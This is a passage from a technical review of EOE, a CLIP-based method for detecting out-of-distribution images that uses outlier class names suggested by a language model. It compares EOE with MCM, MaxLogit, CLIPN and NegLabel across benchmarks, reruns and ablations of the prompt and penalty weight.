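The oracle runs, in which the detector had the outliers' true names, give another yardstick. The share of the distance from MCM to the oracle that EOE covers is

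$$\frac{\text{FPR95}_{\text{MCM}}-\text{FPR95}_{\text{EOE}}}{\text{FPR95}_{\text{MCM}}-\text{FPR95}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

| Test | MCM | EOE | Oracle | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ID datasets, against Places | 2.71% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 98% |
| Small ID datasets, against Textures | 2.96% | 0.64% | 0.17% | 83% |
| ImageNet-1K, against Places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% | 46% |
| ImageNet-1K, against Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% | 1% |
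| Near, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | 11.20% | 9.07% | 0.20% | 19% |
| Fine-grained, four datasets | 68.72% | 60.52% | 40.01% | 29% |

Invented names come close to replacing the true ones only where the task was easy to begin with.

Starting from MCM also overstates EOE's improvement in some rows. MaxLogit, which adds no new names, covers 92% of the distance for the small ID datasets against Places and 16% for fine-grained outliers. If the fine-grained calculation starts from MaxLogit instead, EOE covers 15% of the remaining distance.

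Among the fine-grained datasets, EOE closes 40% of the gap between MCM and detection using the true names on birds, 33% on pet breeds, 28% on cars and 17% on dishes. The low figure for dishes is surprising because a language model can name many dishes, and using the true names removed about three-quarters of MCM's errors there, the largest share of the four datasets.

### Comparison with CLIPN

Cao and colleagues also compared EOE with CLIPN, a detector that trains an extra text encoder on a large set of captioned images so it can represent what an image does not show. EOE needs no such training, so matching CLIPN would be a good result.

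| Average FPR95 | CLIPN | EOE |
|---|---|---|
| Far, four small ID datasets | 0.67% | 0.21% |
| Far, ImageNet-1K | 30.39% | 30.09% |
| Near, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | 10.74% | 9.07% |
| Fine-grained, four datasets | 56.05% | 60.52% |

On ImageNet-1K, EOE and CLIPN wrongly accept about the same share of outliers on average. CLIPN accepts 44.60% of the texture images, 13 points fewer than EOE, but accepts more than EOE on the other three datasets. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, EOE's average falls to 28.35% while CLIPN's rises to 32.43%.

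CLIPN's advantage on fine-grained outliers comes almost entirely from cars, where its FPR95 is 53.33% against EOE's 76.83%. CLIPN is about one point better on birds, and EOE is better on dishes and pet breeds. CLIPN also beats the oracle's 58.31% on cars, so, again, the oracle run is not an upper limit on detector performance.

### Sketches and damaged photographs

Another test used ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet-1K classes, as the ID images. The outliers were the usual four far sets, and EOE reused its labels from ImageNet-1K. MCM's average FPR95 rose from 42.77% on photographs to 70.13% on sketches. EOE's rose from 30.09% to 42.94%, so its lead over MCM grew to 27 points.

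A likely reason is that a sketch of a dog matches "dog" less well than a photograph does. The threshold then has to drop to keep 95% of the sketches, which lets more outliers through. An outlier label such as "waterfall" still fits a photograph of a waterfall and hardly fits the sketch, so the penalty still separates outliers from sketches. The benefit again depends on suitable labels. EOE cut FPR95 from MCM's 62.88% to 23.97% on iNaturalist, but only from 77.84% to 71.00% on textures.

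Cao and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-C photographs with 19 kinds of mild damage, such as noise, fog and blur. EOE had the lowest average FPR95 for 18 of them. The exception was zoom blur, where Energy scored 60.47%, MaxLogit 62.90% and EOE 69.57%. MCM scored 93.25%, so EOE would appear to do well on zoom blur if it were compared only with MCM.

### The penalty weight

The main results all use a penalty weight β of 0.25. Cao and colleagues also tried four other values. The table gives average FPR95 with 500 labels per ID dataset, or three per class in the near test:

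| β | Far, small ID datasets | Far, ImageNet-1K | Near | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 37.54% | 11.45% | 65.39% |
| 0.25 | 0.21% | 30.09% | 9.07% | 60.52% |
| 0.5 | 0.22% | 28.52% | 9.73% | 56.51% |
| 0.75 | 0.24% | 29.55% | 16.62% | 54.52% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 32.12% | 31.30% | 55.55% |

On the small far-outlier sets, β has little effect. On fine-grained outliers, β = 0.75 would have given 54.52%, better than CLIPN. In the near test, the same value gives 16.62%, worse than the 11.20% from MCM without outlier labels, and β = 1 gives nearly three times MCM's figure.

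Setting β = 0 removes the subtraction, so the labels act only through the softmax denominator. EOE is then slightly worse than MCM in the near test and worse than MaxLogit on fine-grained outliers, so its lead over the best baseline in both regimes depends entirely on the subtraction. On ImageNet-1K, the denominator alone provides about two-fifths of the gain.

The best β can differ between outlier datasets even when the ID dataset is the same. On ImageNet-1K, raising β from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers FPR95 on iNaturalist from 12.29% to 7.14% but raises it on textures from 57.53% to 68.18%. A user who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't tell which value to choose. To the paper's credit, its main results use one value throughout, even though other values would have given better results on ImageNet-1K and the fine-grained sets.

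### The number of labels and the prompt

More labels usually help a little in the far and fine-grained regimes. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 500 lowered FPR95 from 33.36% to 30.09% on ImageNet-1K, mostly through better results on iNaturalist, and from 62.23% to 60.52% on fine-grained outliers. With dishes as ID, however, FPR95 rose from 38.36% with 100 labels to 42.63% with 300, then fell to 37.95% with 500.

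In the near test, the two ID datasets respond in opposite ways:

| Labels per ID class | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 5.00% | 17.40% |
| 1 | 7.40% | 9.40% |
| 3 | 4.20% | 13.93% |
| 10 | 3.63% | 16.20% |

With ImageNet-10 as ID, one outlier label per class is worse than none, and ten are better than three. With ImageNet-20, one is clearly best, and ten remove most of the benefit. Perhaps, despite the limit on cosine similarity, the extra labels for ImageNet-20 increasingly resemble its ID classes, which include several amphibians and several vehicles. The three labels per class used in the main results are a compromise, since the two datasets do best with different numbers.

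The choice of prompt also affects detection. With the far prompt, EOE had a lower FPR95 than MCM in four of the six near and fine-grained tests. In the near regime, switching from the near prompt to the far prompt lowered EOE's average FPR95 from 9.07% to about 8.4%, because the far prompt worked better for ImageNet-20.

The far prompt was less successful on fine-grained outliers. It raised the average over the four datasets from 60.52% to about 65.3%, slightly worse than MaxLogit's 64.11%. Much of the increase came from pet breeds, where the figure rose from 52.55% with the fine-grained prompt to 67.27% with the far one. The largest fine-grained gain therefore depends on knowing in advance that the outliers will be other breeds.

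### Other language models and image encoders

Five language models wrote labels for the same three tests, ImageNet-1K against textures, ImageNet-1K against NINCO, and dishes against other dishes:

| Source of labels | Textures | NINCO | Dishes | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85% | 79.40% | 43.38% | 60.21% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 57.55% | 73.63% | 37.95% | 56.37% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.40% | 73.80% | 37.08% | 55.09% |
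| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.95% | 73.70% | 33.48% | 54.71% |
| Gemini Pro | 56.56% | 72.88% | 33.73% | 54.39% |
| GPT-4 | 53.65% | 73.41% | 35.66% | 54.24% |

EOE improves on MCM with all five language models, and its averages differ by no more than about two points. GPT-3.5, which produced the main results, has the worst average, so those results may slightly understate the method's performance. The ranking does not follow the models' general ability very closely, since the open-weight Mixtral did better on dishes than GPT-4. The AUROC averages are closer still, ranging from 84.85% to 85.19%, compared with 84.04% for MCM.

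These models date from 2023 and early 2024. A stronger one might write better labels, but results varied little between these models, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement from the language model alone. On textures, even GPT-4's labels closed only about an eighth of the gap to the oracle.

EOE's gain on ImageNet-1K also carries over to other image encoders. Cao and colleagues tested six more versions of CLIP and three other vision-language models, and EOE's average FPR95 was 10 to 23 points lower than MCM's with all nine. On textures, the difference was small with every model, and EOE did slightly worse than MCM with three of them.

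### A rerun on harder benchmarks

Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Tokyo University of Science provide a check from outside the original team. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, ran EOE, MCM and seven other detectors based on CLIP. They report only AUROC:

| Test | MCM | EOE | CLIPN |
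|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, far outliers | 90.52% | 93.11% | 93.76% |
| ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO together | 63.72% | 67.85% | 82.51% |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32% | 77.07% | 77.08% |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.83% | 71.76% | 69.81% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 76.42% | 62.71% | 61.60% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.80% | 55.45% | 55.89% |

Their ImageNet-X benchmark tests close outliers on a larger scale than ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. It splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD. The split divides groups that share a parent in WordNet, so a Dalmatian can be ID while a Great Pyrenees is an outlier. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to images with a different style or quality. EOE beats MCM by about three points on both benchmarks, which supports the claim that invented names help with close outliers.

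In the rerun on SSB-hard and NINCO, EOE beats MCM by about four points, a larger gain than in the original paper, partly because MCM scores lower. The AUROC for two pooled outlier sets is a weighted average of their separate AUROCs, so Cao and colleagues' figures imply a pooled score for MCM between 64.69% and 74.27%. The rerun's 63.72% is below that range, so the set-ups must differ. CLIPN beats EOE by almost 15 points on this test.

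EOE scores almost 14 points below MCM on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The ID classes are 91 animal species, and the outliers are 90 other species plus frames with no animal. CLIP names the right species in only 8% to 15% of the ID images, so MCM's 76% may come partly from a simpler cue, such as whether the frame contains an animal. If EOE's outlier labels were mostly other animals, they would match frames with animals better than empty ones, and EOE would penalise ID images more than empty frames. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the result of NegLabel, which draws its outlier labels from a large general vocabulary and scored 78.74%.

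The satellite images cover 62 kinds of building and land use, half of which are ID. No method exceeded 57% on them, so EOE's advantage over MCM matters little in practice. Noda and colleagues did not test MaxLogit, which scored closest to EOE in several of the original tests.

### A rerun with labels from LLaVA

A second rerun is less favourable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, tested EOE as a baseline for their own method, MM-OOD, which also shows images to the model that writes the labels. Both methods used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a fairly small model that can process images as well as text. On the four small ID datasets, the average far results were:

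| Method | FPR95, original paper | FPR95, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 2.68% | 5.84% |
| MaxLogit | 0.69% | 1.59% |
| EOE | 0.21% | 2.02% with 4 labels per class, 1.65% with 12 |

EOE still beats MCM by a wide margin but no longer beats MaxLogit. With 12 labels per class, it is clearly ahead of MaxLogit only on cars, where both have an FPR95 below 0.4%.

LLaVA's labels can't be the only reason for the change, because the baselines changed too and they use no outlier labels. The largest shift is on birds against iNaturalist, where MaxLogit's FPR95 is 15.31% in the rerun and 0.35% in the original. One possible cause is the choice of outlier images. Xu and colleagues describe iNaturalist as having more than 8,000 species, which would include birds, while Cao and colleagues used a sample of 10,000 images chosen to exclude the ID classes. Comparing methods within each paper is therefore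 more informative than comparing results between the two.

On ImageNet-1K, EOE's average far FPR95 in the rerun was between 58% and 60%, about twice the original 30.09%. On iNaturalist it was about 70%, compared with 12.29% in the original, while on textures it was slightly lower than in the original. The ImageNet-1K comparison covers only EOE and MM-OOD, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the images.

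In the near test, EOE averaged 6.69%, compared with 7.39% for MCM. With ImageNet-10 as ID, EOE's 7.01% was worse than MCM's 5.72%. With ImageNet-20, EOE's 6.37% was better than MCM's 9.05% but only slightly better than MaxLogit's 6.72%. The oracle figures in this table match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places, although every other row differs, so they were probably copied and can't serve as a limit for the rerun.

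EOE also appears more sensitive to its settings in the rerun than in the original paper. On dishes, asking for 40 broad categories instead of 20 lowered FPR95 from 2.22% to 1.22%, which moved EOE from behind MaxLogit (1.93%) to ahead of it. With 20 categories, labels from another model, Qwen2-VL, gave 4.22%, worse than MCM's 2.95%. With six labels per class and 20 categories, raising the penalty weight β from 0.25 to 0.75 increased FPR95 on dishes from 2.21% to 7.25%. In the original paper, with 500 labels from GPT-3.5, the same change increased it only from 0.65% to 0.75%.

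## Why do invented class names help, and when do they not?

An outlier label can help even when it doesn't name the outlier. Cao and colleagues give the example of a steam locomotive shown to a detector with the ten ID classes of ImageNet-10, which include a container ship, a garbage truck, a sports car and a warplane, but no rail vehicle. The language model suggested "submarine" as an outlier label, but not "steam locomotive". CLIP gives pictures of steam locomotives a higher similarity to "submarine" than to any ID class or other suggested label, perhaps because both are long, dark metal cylinders. This match lowers the score of an image that MCM might have accepted as a truck.

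The same thing happens when the two datasets are swapped. Antelopes are then outliers, and they match "giraffe", a label the model probably generated as a look-alike for the ID class "zebra".

Cao and colleagues illustrate both cases with two-dimensional plots of the softmax outputs. With only the ID names, outliers from different classes tend to fall into one cluster. They tend to form a separate cluster for each class when the invented labels are used. The plots show how a wrong name can help, but not how often it catches an outlier that would otherwise be missed. The best-known example comes from a test with ImageNet-10 as ID, where the labels made little difference. EOE's whole gain over MCM was about eight images in 1,000.

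### What a label has to do

Lee and colleagues describe three properties of CLIP's shared image-text space that make this kind of detection possible. They tested these properties with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and the usual four far out-of-distribution datasets as outliers.

First, an ID image is, on average, closer to its own class name than to any other ID name. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the true name and 0.22 for the closest wrong one. The order is more reliable than the size of the gap, because 0.51 is about twice the cosine similarities that Ming and colleagues found for CLIP.

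MCM and MaxLogit rely on the second property, namely that the best ID name fits ID images better than it fits outliers. The two groups overlap, and in a two-dimensional plot the textures lie close to the ID images.

The third is that comparing an image with ID names and outlier texts together separates the groups better than ID names alone. This cannot hold for every choice of text. Write $s_{\text{ID}}$ for an image's highest cosine with an ID name and $s_{\text{out}}$ for its highest cosine with an outlier label, and suppose the score is $s_{\text{ID}} - \beta s_{\text{out}}$. The difference between the average scores of ID images and outliers is

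$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[s_{\text{ID}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[s_{\text{ID}}]\big)+\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[s_{\text{out}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[s_{\text{out}}]\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is the difference without any labels. The labels widen it only if they fit the outliers better than they fit the ID images. Invented numbers for a list of vehicles, with locomotives as the outliers and β = 0.25, show three possible outcomes:

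| Label | Average cosine with ID images | Average cosine with outliers | Difference between average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.020 |
| Submarine | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.030 |
| Pineapple | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| Vehicle | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.015 |

The average scores show why an invented label shouldn't be judged by whether it is correct. "Submarine" helps detect locomotives even though it is the wrong name for them, while the accurate label "vehicle" makes detection worse. Detection also depends on how widely the scores spread, which the averages don't capture.

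A result from Lee and colleagues fits the last row. On four ID datasets, covering pets, dishes, birds and dog breeds, they added the name of the broad category, such as "a photo of a pet", to the outlier texts. Detection became clearly worse on all four. A photograph of a Siamese cat fits "pet" very well, so the extra text lowers the scores of images the detector should accept. EOE's far prompt risks the same damage if the language model returns the broad categories themselves.

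The texts may not need to name a particular thing. Lee and colleagues describe their outlier texts as abstract phrases, such as "an unrelated object", and use as many of them as there are ID classes. With ViT-B/16, the CLIP model that Cao and colleagues used, these texts gave an average FPR95 of 32.87% on ImageNet-1K. EOE scored 30.09% with its subtraction and 37.54% without it, and the version without it is closest to Lee and colleagues' formula. On textures, the phrases gave 47.38%, ten points better than EOE's language-model labels. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. Some of the texts may also be more specific than the example suggests, because Lee and colleagues took them from earlier methods, including one that uses ordinary nouns.

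### A gain that needs no good labels

Some of EOE's advantage over MCM may have nothing to do with what the labels mean. Suppose all L outlier labels fit every image equally badly, so that their cosines are constants. They then carry no information about any image. In the first-order expansion of the EOE score, the constants drop out of the ranking, and what remains is

$$s_{\text{ID}} - (1-\beta)\,\frac{K}{K+L}\,\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$$

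where $\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$ is the image's average cosine with the K ID names. MCM subtracts the whole of that average, and MaxLogit subtracts none of it. With 50 dishes, 500 labels and β = 0.25, the factor in front of the average is 0.07. Useless labels would therefore turn MCM into something very close to MaxLogit.

This argument follows from the formula and is not one that Cao and colleagues make, but their results fit it. They ran EOE with the far prompt on the near and fine-grained tests, where its labels should be least suitable. The table gives FPR95:

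| ID classes | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE, far prompt | EOE, matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5.00% | 9.70% | 5.47% | 4.20% |
| ImageNet-20 | 17.40% | 14.00% | 11.40% | 13.93% |
| Birds | 83.58% | 76.89% | 77.84% | 74.74% |
| Cars | 83.99% | 72.18% | 76.24% | 76.83% |
| Dishes | 43.38% | 41.73% | 39.98% | 37.95% |
| Pet breeds | 63.92% | 65.66% | 67.27% | 52.55% |

In each of the six tests, EOE with the far prompt and MaxLogit either both beat MCM or both lose to it. Six tests are few, and the far labels clearly add something beyond what MaxLogit provides on ImageNet-20 and dishes, where EOE does better than both baselines. On birds and cars, however, MaxLogit gets a lower FPR95 than EOE with the far prompt and needs no invented labels.

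Results with the matching prompt show where the names themselves matter. On pet breeds, EOE with the names of other breeds is 13 points below MaxLogit, a gap that no list of constants could produce. On cars, EOE with the names of other cars is more than four points above MaxLogit.

The effect should be weaker on ImageNet-1K. With 1,000 ID names and 500 invented labels, the factor is 0.5, so the score keeps half of MCM's correction for the average. MaxLogit does much worse than MCM on that dataset's far outliers, so weakening the correction is a disadvantage there. EOE's 12.68-point gain must therefore come from labels that fit the outliers.

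### Does the label have to look like an ID class?

Cao and colleagues prompted a language model for classes that look like the ID classes. To test whether visual resemblance matters, they also tried a "dissimilar" prompt, which asked for classes that look different from the ID classes, and a neutral prompt, which didn't mention appearance. For the ID class "horse", the original prompt produced zebra, giraffe and deer. The dissimilar prompt produced pineapple, laptop and mountain, and the neutral prompt produced pineapple, laptop and sunglasses.

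| Labels | ImageNet-1K, against Textures | ImageNet-1K, against NINCO | Dishes, against other dishes | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 57.55% | 73.63% | 37.95% | 56.37% | 84.85% |
| Deliberately dissimilar | 58.86% | 75.10% | 40.00% | 57.98% | 84.58% |
| Arbitrary | 60.69% | 79.36% | 41.89% | 60.64% | 83.39% |
| None (MCM) | 57.85% | 79.40% | 43.38% | 60.21% | 84.04% |

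Look-alike labels have the lowest FPR95 in all three tests, which supports the prompt Cao and colleagues chose. But labels that look nothing like the ID classes still achieve more than half of the average gain over MCM (2.23 of 3.84 points). The remaining 1.61 points are less than the 2.13-point gap between the best and worst of the five language models in the same three tests. Cao and colleagues don't report how much their repeated runs varied, so the 1.61-point difference is hard to judge.

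If resemblance were the main cause, arbitrary labels should score between look-alikes and dissimilar ones. Instead they came last, and on average did slightly worse than no labels. The condition on useful labels suggests why: a label chosen to look unlike the ID classes is at least unlikely to penalise ID images, whereas an arbitrary one may resemble an ID class by chance. That chance is high in the two of the three tests that use ImageNet-1K, whose classes include pineapples, laptops and sunglasses.

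On dishes, arbitrary labels gave an FPR95 of 41.89%, almost the same as MaxLogit's 41.73%, as the formula predicts for labels that carry no information. Look-alike names improved on MaxLogit by almost four points, so those names did contribute.

The worked example in the near versions of these prompts makes the comparison slightly less clear. One prompt lists trumpets, helmets and rucksacks as classes that look like a water jug, and another lists them as classes that do not. The answers for "horse" suggest that the language model followed the instruction despite the contradiction, but a test with a suitable example for each wording would make the comparison clearer.

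For far outliers, Xu and colleagues' MM-OOD instead selects labels as unlike the ID classes as possible. They had found that showing the model photographs of the ID classes kept its suggestions close to those classes and made far detection worse. So they had an image generator draw a suggested outlier and showed that picture to the model, which then suggested labels further from the ID classes.

With 12 labels per class, this lowered the average FPR95 on the four small ID datasets from EOE's 1.65% to 1.43%. Most of the gain came from dishes, where FPR95 fell from 2.22% to 1.12%, while results on birds and pets got slightly worse. The procedure changes several things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of dissimilarity, but they show that labels chosen to be dissimilar can match or beat look-alikes in far OOD detection.

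These results suggest that inventing a class that resembles an ID class helps only when the outliers also resemble that ID class, because the invented name is then likely to fit them.

### The labels for ImageNet-1K

Cao and colleagues do not analyse the labels they print for ImageNet-1K, so the following interpretation is not a published finding.

The landscapes and flowers that fill the list resemble three of the four far test sets. SUN and Places consist of scenes, and iNaturalist includes flowering plants. EOE removed 60% of MCM's errors on iNaturalist, 46% on SUN and 33% on Places, but less than 1% on Textures.

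The printed labels cannot explain the whole pattern, because they come from a run with 300 labels. FPR95 on iNaturalist was 20.19% in that run and fell to 12.29% with 500 labels, so something in the longer lists must have suited wild species especially well.

The invented names may match the test sets because of the worked example in the far prompt. ImageNet-1K consists mostly of animals and manufactured objects, which don't obviously suggest scenery such as a lavender field. If the example steered the model towards scenery, it gave the detector a hint about the outliers, even if unintentionally. Running the prompt with other examples would settle this, but Cao and colleagues report no such test.

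Some of the labels also describe ID classes. Besides balloons and coral reefs, ImageNet-1K includes volcanoes, valleys, lakesides, seashores and alps. The list of labels has "Majestic volcano eruption", "Lush green valley", "Serene lake scene" and "Snowy alpine landscape", none of which string matching would catch.

FPR95 is measured at a threshold that allows the detector to reject 5% of ID images, and ten scenery classes make up only 1% of ImageNet-1K's test images. The detector could therefore reject every volcano and every valley with little effect on the published FPR95, even though this would be a serious fault for a user who needs to recognise volcanoes.

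The list also has smaller defects. A few entries are two labels run together, such as "Desert oasis with camels- Lavender field", apparently because a program failed to split them, and CLIP encodes each pair as a single name. Some entries are repeated. The repeats don't change the penalty, which depends only on the best match, but if the detector keeps them, they give those few scenes extra weight in the softmax denominator.

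### Rewording and image noise

Many of the printed labels are short phrases with an adjective or two, such as "Majestic waterfall cascade". Wording matters because CLIP gives each phrasing a different vector. Lee and colleagues measured the effect by rewriting the ID texts with synonyms, paraphrases and altered sentence structure while leaving the outlier texts alone. AUROC tended to fall as the new texts got further from the originals in CLIP's space, with a correlation of about −0.42.

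Squaring that correlation gives 0.18, so the distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in AUROC. The correlation also doesn't show how many points a typical rewording lowers AUROC. Lee and colleagues go further and call these detectors vulnerable to disturbed text, including typing errors and deliberate attacks. Their evidence is indirect, since the experiment varied the length and vocabulary of the outlier texts. Results on iNaturalist were best with texts of moderate length, while results on textures could get worse as the texts grew longer.

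Cao and colleagues also tested different sentences around the class names, which helps in judging the size of the invented labels' effect. They replaced the single sentence "a photo of a …" with the five sentences that Ming and colleagues had used. On ImageNet-1K, EOE's average FPR95 improved with all seven CLIP models, by between 0.01 and 2.56 points. MCM's improved with three and worsened with four, by up to 2.33 points. With ViT-B/16, the new sentences lowered EOE's FPR95 on textures from 57.53% to 53.95% but raised it on iNaturalist from 12.29% to 15.24%. The invented labels had improved the textures result by only 0.32 points, about a tenth of the improvement from the new sentences.

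Lee and colleagues contrast this sensitivity with a tolerance of noisy or blurred images. AUROC stayed nearly level when they added most types of noise or blur, even at high strength. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it more.

They damaged the ID images and the outliers alike, though, which keeps the comparison between the two groups fair. Cao and colleagues damaged only the ID images, at the mildest of five levels, and the results were much worse. Slight Gaussian noise raised EOE's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 30.09% to 45.59%, and snow raised it to 66.26%. The same Gaussian noise raised MCM's from 42.77% to 71.30%. As with the sketches, the likely cause is that the ID images match their own class names less well.

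Neither experiment quite matches a camera that gets dirty after installation. The noise would then affect every image, as in Lee and colleagues' test, but the threshold would still have been set on clean images. The detector could therefore reject far more than 5% of ID images, even if AUROC did not fall.

### What the user has to know about the outliers

Cao and colleagues call EOE "OOD-Agnostic", meaning that it requires no prior knowledge of the outliers. This is correct in the sense that EOE uses no outlier images or true outlier names, but the right choice of prompt still depends on which outliers will appear.

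Cao and colleagues call the restriction minimal because the far prompt alone beats MCM in most of the near and fine-grained tests. Pet breeds are one of the two exceptions by FPR95, but EOE's AUROC there with the far prompt was 88.21%, more than three points above MCM's. EOE therefore ranked images better overall but accepted more outliers at the usual threshold.

MCM is an easy baseline to beat in these tests. EOE with the far prompt has a lower FPR95 than the best of MCM, MaxLogit and Energy in only two of the six tests, ImageNet-20 and dishes. A user who knows nothing about the outliers can still use EOE, but there is little evidence that it will do better than a well-chosen baseline outside the far regime.

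The prompt designed for a task does not always work best. For cars and ImageNet-20, the far prompt gave better results. A user who knows whether to expect far, near or fine-grained outliers may therefore still choose the wrong prompt, and cannot compare the prompts without real outliers. MM-OOD does not remove this problem, because it has separate procedures for near and far outliers.

A deployed bird classifier might receive unlisted warblers, bats and photographs of car parks. One could merge the labels from all three prompts into a single list. Cao and colleagues do not test this, and the result is hard to predict, because each added label may help detect more outliers but may also penalise more ID images.

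### What the models may have seen before

The tests use public datasets, whose class names may also have been in the language model's training text. In the fine-grained test on dishes, the model receives 50 of the 101 class names in Food-101 and has to suggest other dishes. If its training text included the full list, it could produce the missing names from memory. It could not do that for a company's private catalogue, so the test would overstate how well EOE works elsewhere.

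Some of the printed answers, such as pizza, are Food-101 classes, but the model need not have memorised the dataset to produce them, since anyone listing dishes would soon name pizza. Other answers, such as durian and affogato, are not in Food-101, so the model was not simply reciting the class list.

The detection results also count against complete recall. With the 51 true names, FPR95 on dishes was 11.34%. With EOE's 500 generated labels, enough to include all 51, it was 37.95%. Either many of the true names were missing, or they were present and the other labels cancelled most of their benefit. Comparing the generated lists with the held-out names would show which happened, but Cao and colleagues do not report how many names matched. A stronger test would use a class list published after the language model's training ended.

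CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably include most of the "unknown" classes in these tests. The tests allow this, and the method depends on it, because CLIP can match a locomotive with "submarine" only if it has learned something about both. The results therefore apply to things that are familiar to CLIP but missing from the list of known classes, and may not carry over to things that rarely appear with captions, such as a new industrial part or a rare defect.

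Lee and colleagues' comparison of models gives some indication that training data matters. They ran the same method with two models of the same design, ViT-B/16, one trained by OpenAI and the other by the open-source project OpenCLIP on a different collection of captioned images:

| FPR95, ImageNet-1K as ID | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 23.80% | 18.30% |
| SUN | 30.52% | 38.21% |
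| Places | 29.82% | 33.07% |
| Textures | 47.38% | 55.43% |

The second model is better on wild species and worse on everything else. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences in the training data may explain such contrasts. This result hints that the outliers a detector misses depend on its image model's training data, but it doesn't establish this, because other details of training may also have differed.

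### Classes the language model does not know

Cao and colleagues fall back on MCM when the language model's response indicates that it does not recognise specialised or very new ID classes. This safeguard can fail if the language model is overconfident, and also because MCM relies on CLIP to interpret the same class names. A class too specialised or too recent for a large language model is likely to be unfamiliar to CLIP too, and MCM would then be comparing images with names that CLIP represents poorly.

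In Noda and colleagues' wildlife-camera test, CLIP recognised few of the species and EOE performed far worse than MCM. The test shows that invented class names can badly hurt detection when CLIP does not know the classes. The animals have established names that a language model may well know, so asking it about them might not have revealed the problem. Checking CLIP's accuracy on a few labelled ID images would be a more direct safeguard, but the method would then need more than class names.

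As Cao and colleagues describe it, the fallback also applies to the whole list of classes or not at all. If the model does not recognise 20 of 1,000 classes, abandoning the labels for the other 980 would be wasteful. The near prompt handles one class at a time, so the user could skip the unfamiliar ones. For the far prompt, the model needs only a broad idea of the classes, and it can still place a beetle it has never heard of among insects if the rest of the list makes that clear. Unfamiliar classes cause the most trouble in fine-grained detection, because the model has to name further members of a category it barely knows.

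The other remedy is to describe in the prompt what the unfamiliar classes look like, which could help the language model suggest look-alikes. CLIP would still receive only the class names, unless the user also added the descriptions to CLIP's text input. Cao and colleagues report no experiment with either remedy.

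## Are there better sources of outlier labels than a language model?

Outlier labels can also come from a caption generator, a dictionary or the images that arrive during testing. They differ in what the user must supply and the kind of label they produce. NegLabel, the dictionary method, selects names unlike the ID classes, which is almost the opposite of EOE's search for look-alikes.

### Captions and a trained "no"

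ZOC, the 2022 method that writes candidate names for every test image, has a clear advantage over EOE because its caption generator receives the photograph. It can propose "zebra" when the image shows a zebra, whereas EOE's language model has to generate its labels in advance, without the image. But ZOC's generator also proposes words for ID images. For a photograph of a spaniel whose breed is an ID class, it might produce "puppy" or "lawn", and these words then compete with the correct name.

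With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, ZOC does much worse than MCM, which uses no outlier labels. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* that ZOC's average FPR95 on the four usual far sets is 85.19%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. On textures, ZOC's FPR95 is 98.90%, which is worse than random. They suggest the generator may fail to produce useful candidates when there are so many ID classes. ZOC also needs extra data to train the generator, which must run on every test image.

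CLIPN needs no list of outlier labels because its extra text encoder represents a prompt containing "no" as the absence of a class. The encoder is trained once and then works with any ID list. CLIPN roughly matched EOE on far outliers for ImageNet-1K and, in Noda and colleagues' rerun, was well ahead of it on SSB-hard and NINCO.

### Ten thousand words from WordNet

NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet. It measures how far each word is from the ID names and keeps the 10,000 furthest. Write $t_w$ for the CLIP text vector of a candidate word and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ for those of the ID names. The distance is

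$$d(w) = \text{percentile}_{5}\,\{-\cos(t_w, t_1),\; \dots,\; -\cos(t_w, t_K)\}$$

NegLabel scores each word by the 5th percentile of its distances to the ID names, rather than by its distance to the closest one, so that a few unusual ID names cannot rule out an otherwise useful word. With 1,000 ID classes, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name.

The percentile rule can select a synonym for a class name when few other classes are similar. A synonym for "volcano" is close to only one or two ImageNet-1K names, so NegLabel may select it and penalise real volcanoes, as EOE does with "Majestic volcano eruption". Words for dogs will rarely be selected, because ImageNet-1K contains more than a hundred dog breeds and any word for a dog is close to more than 50 names.

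Selecting the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and comparing an image with all 10,000 of them takes about a millisecond. The user needs no language model and doesn't have to say whether the outliers will be far or near.

### A score that adds up weak matches

With $s_1, \dots, s_K$ as the ID cosines and $s_{K+1}, \dots, s_{K+M}$ as those of the M outlier labels, the NegLabel score is

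$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=K+1}^{K+M} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

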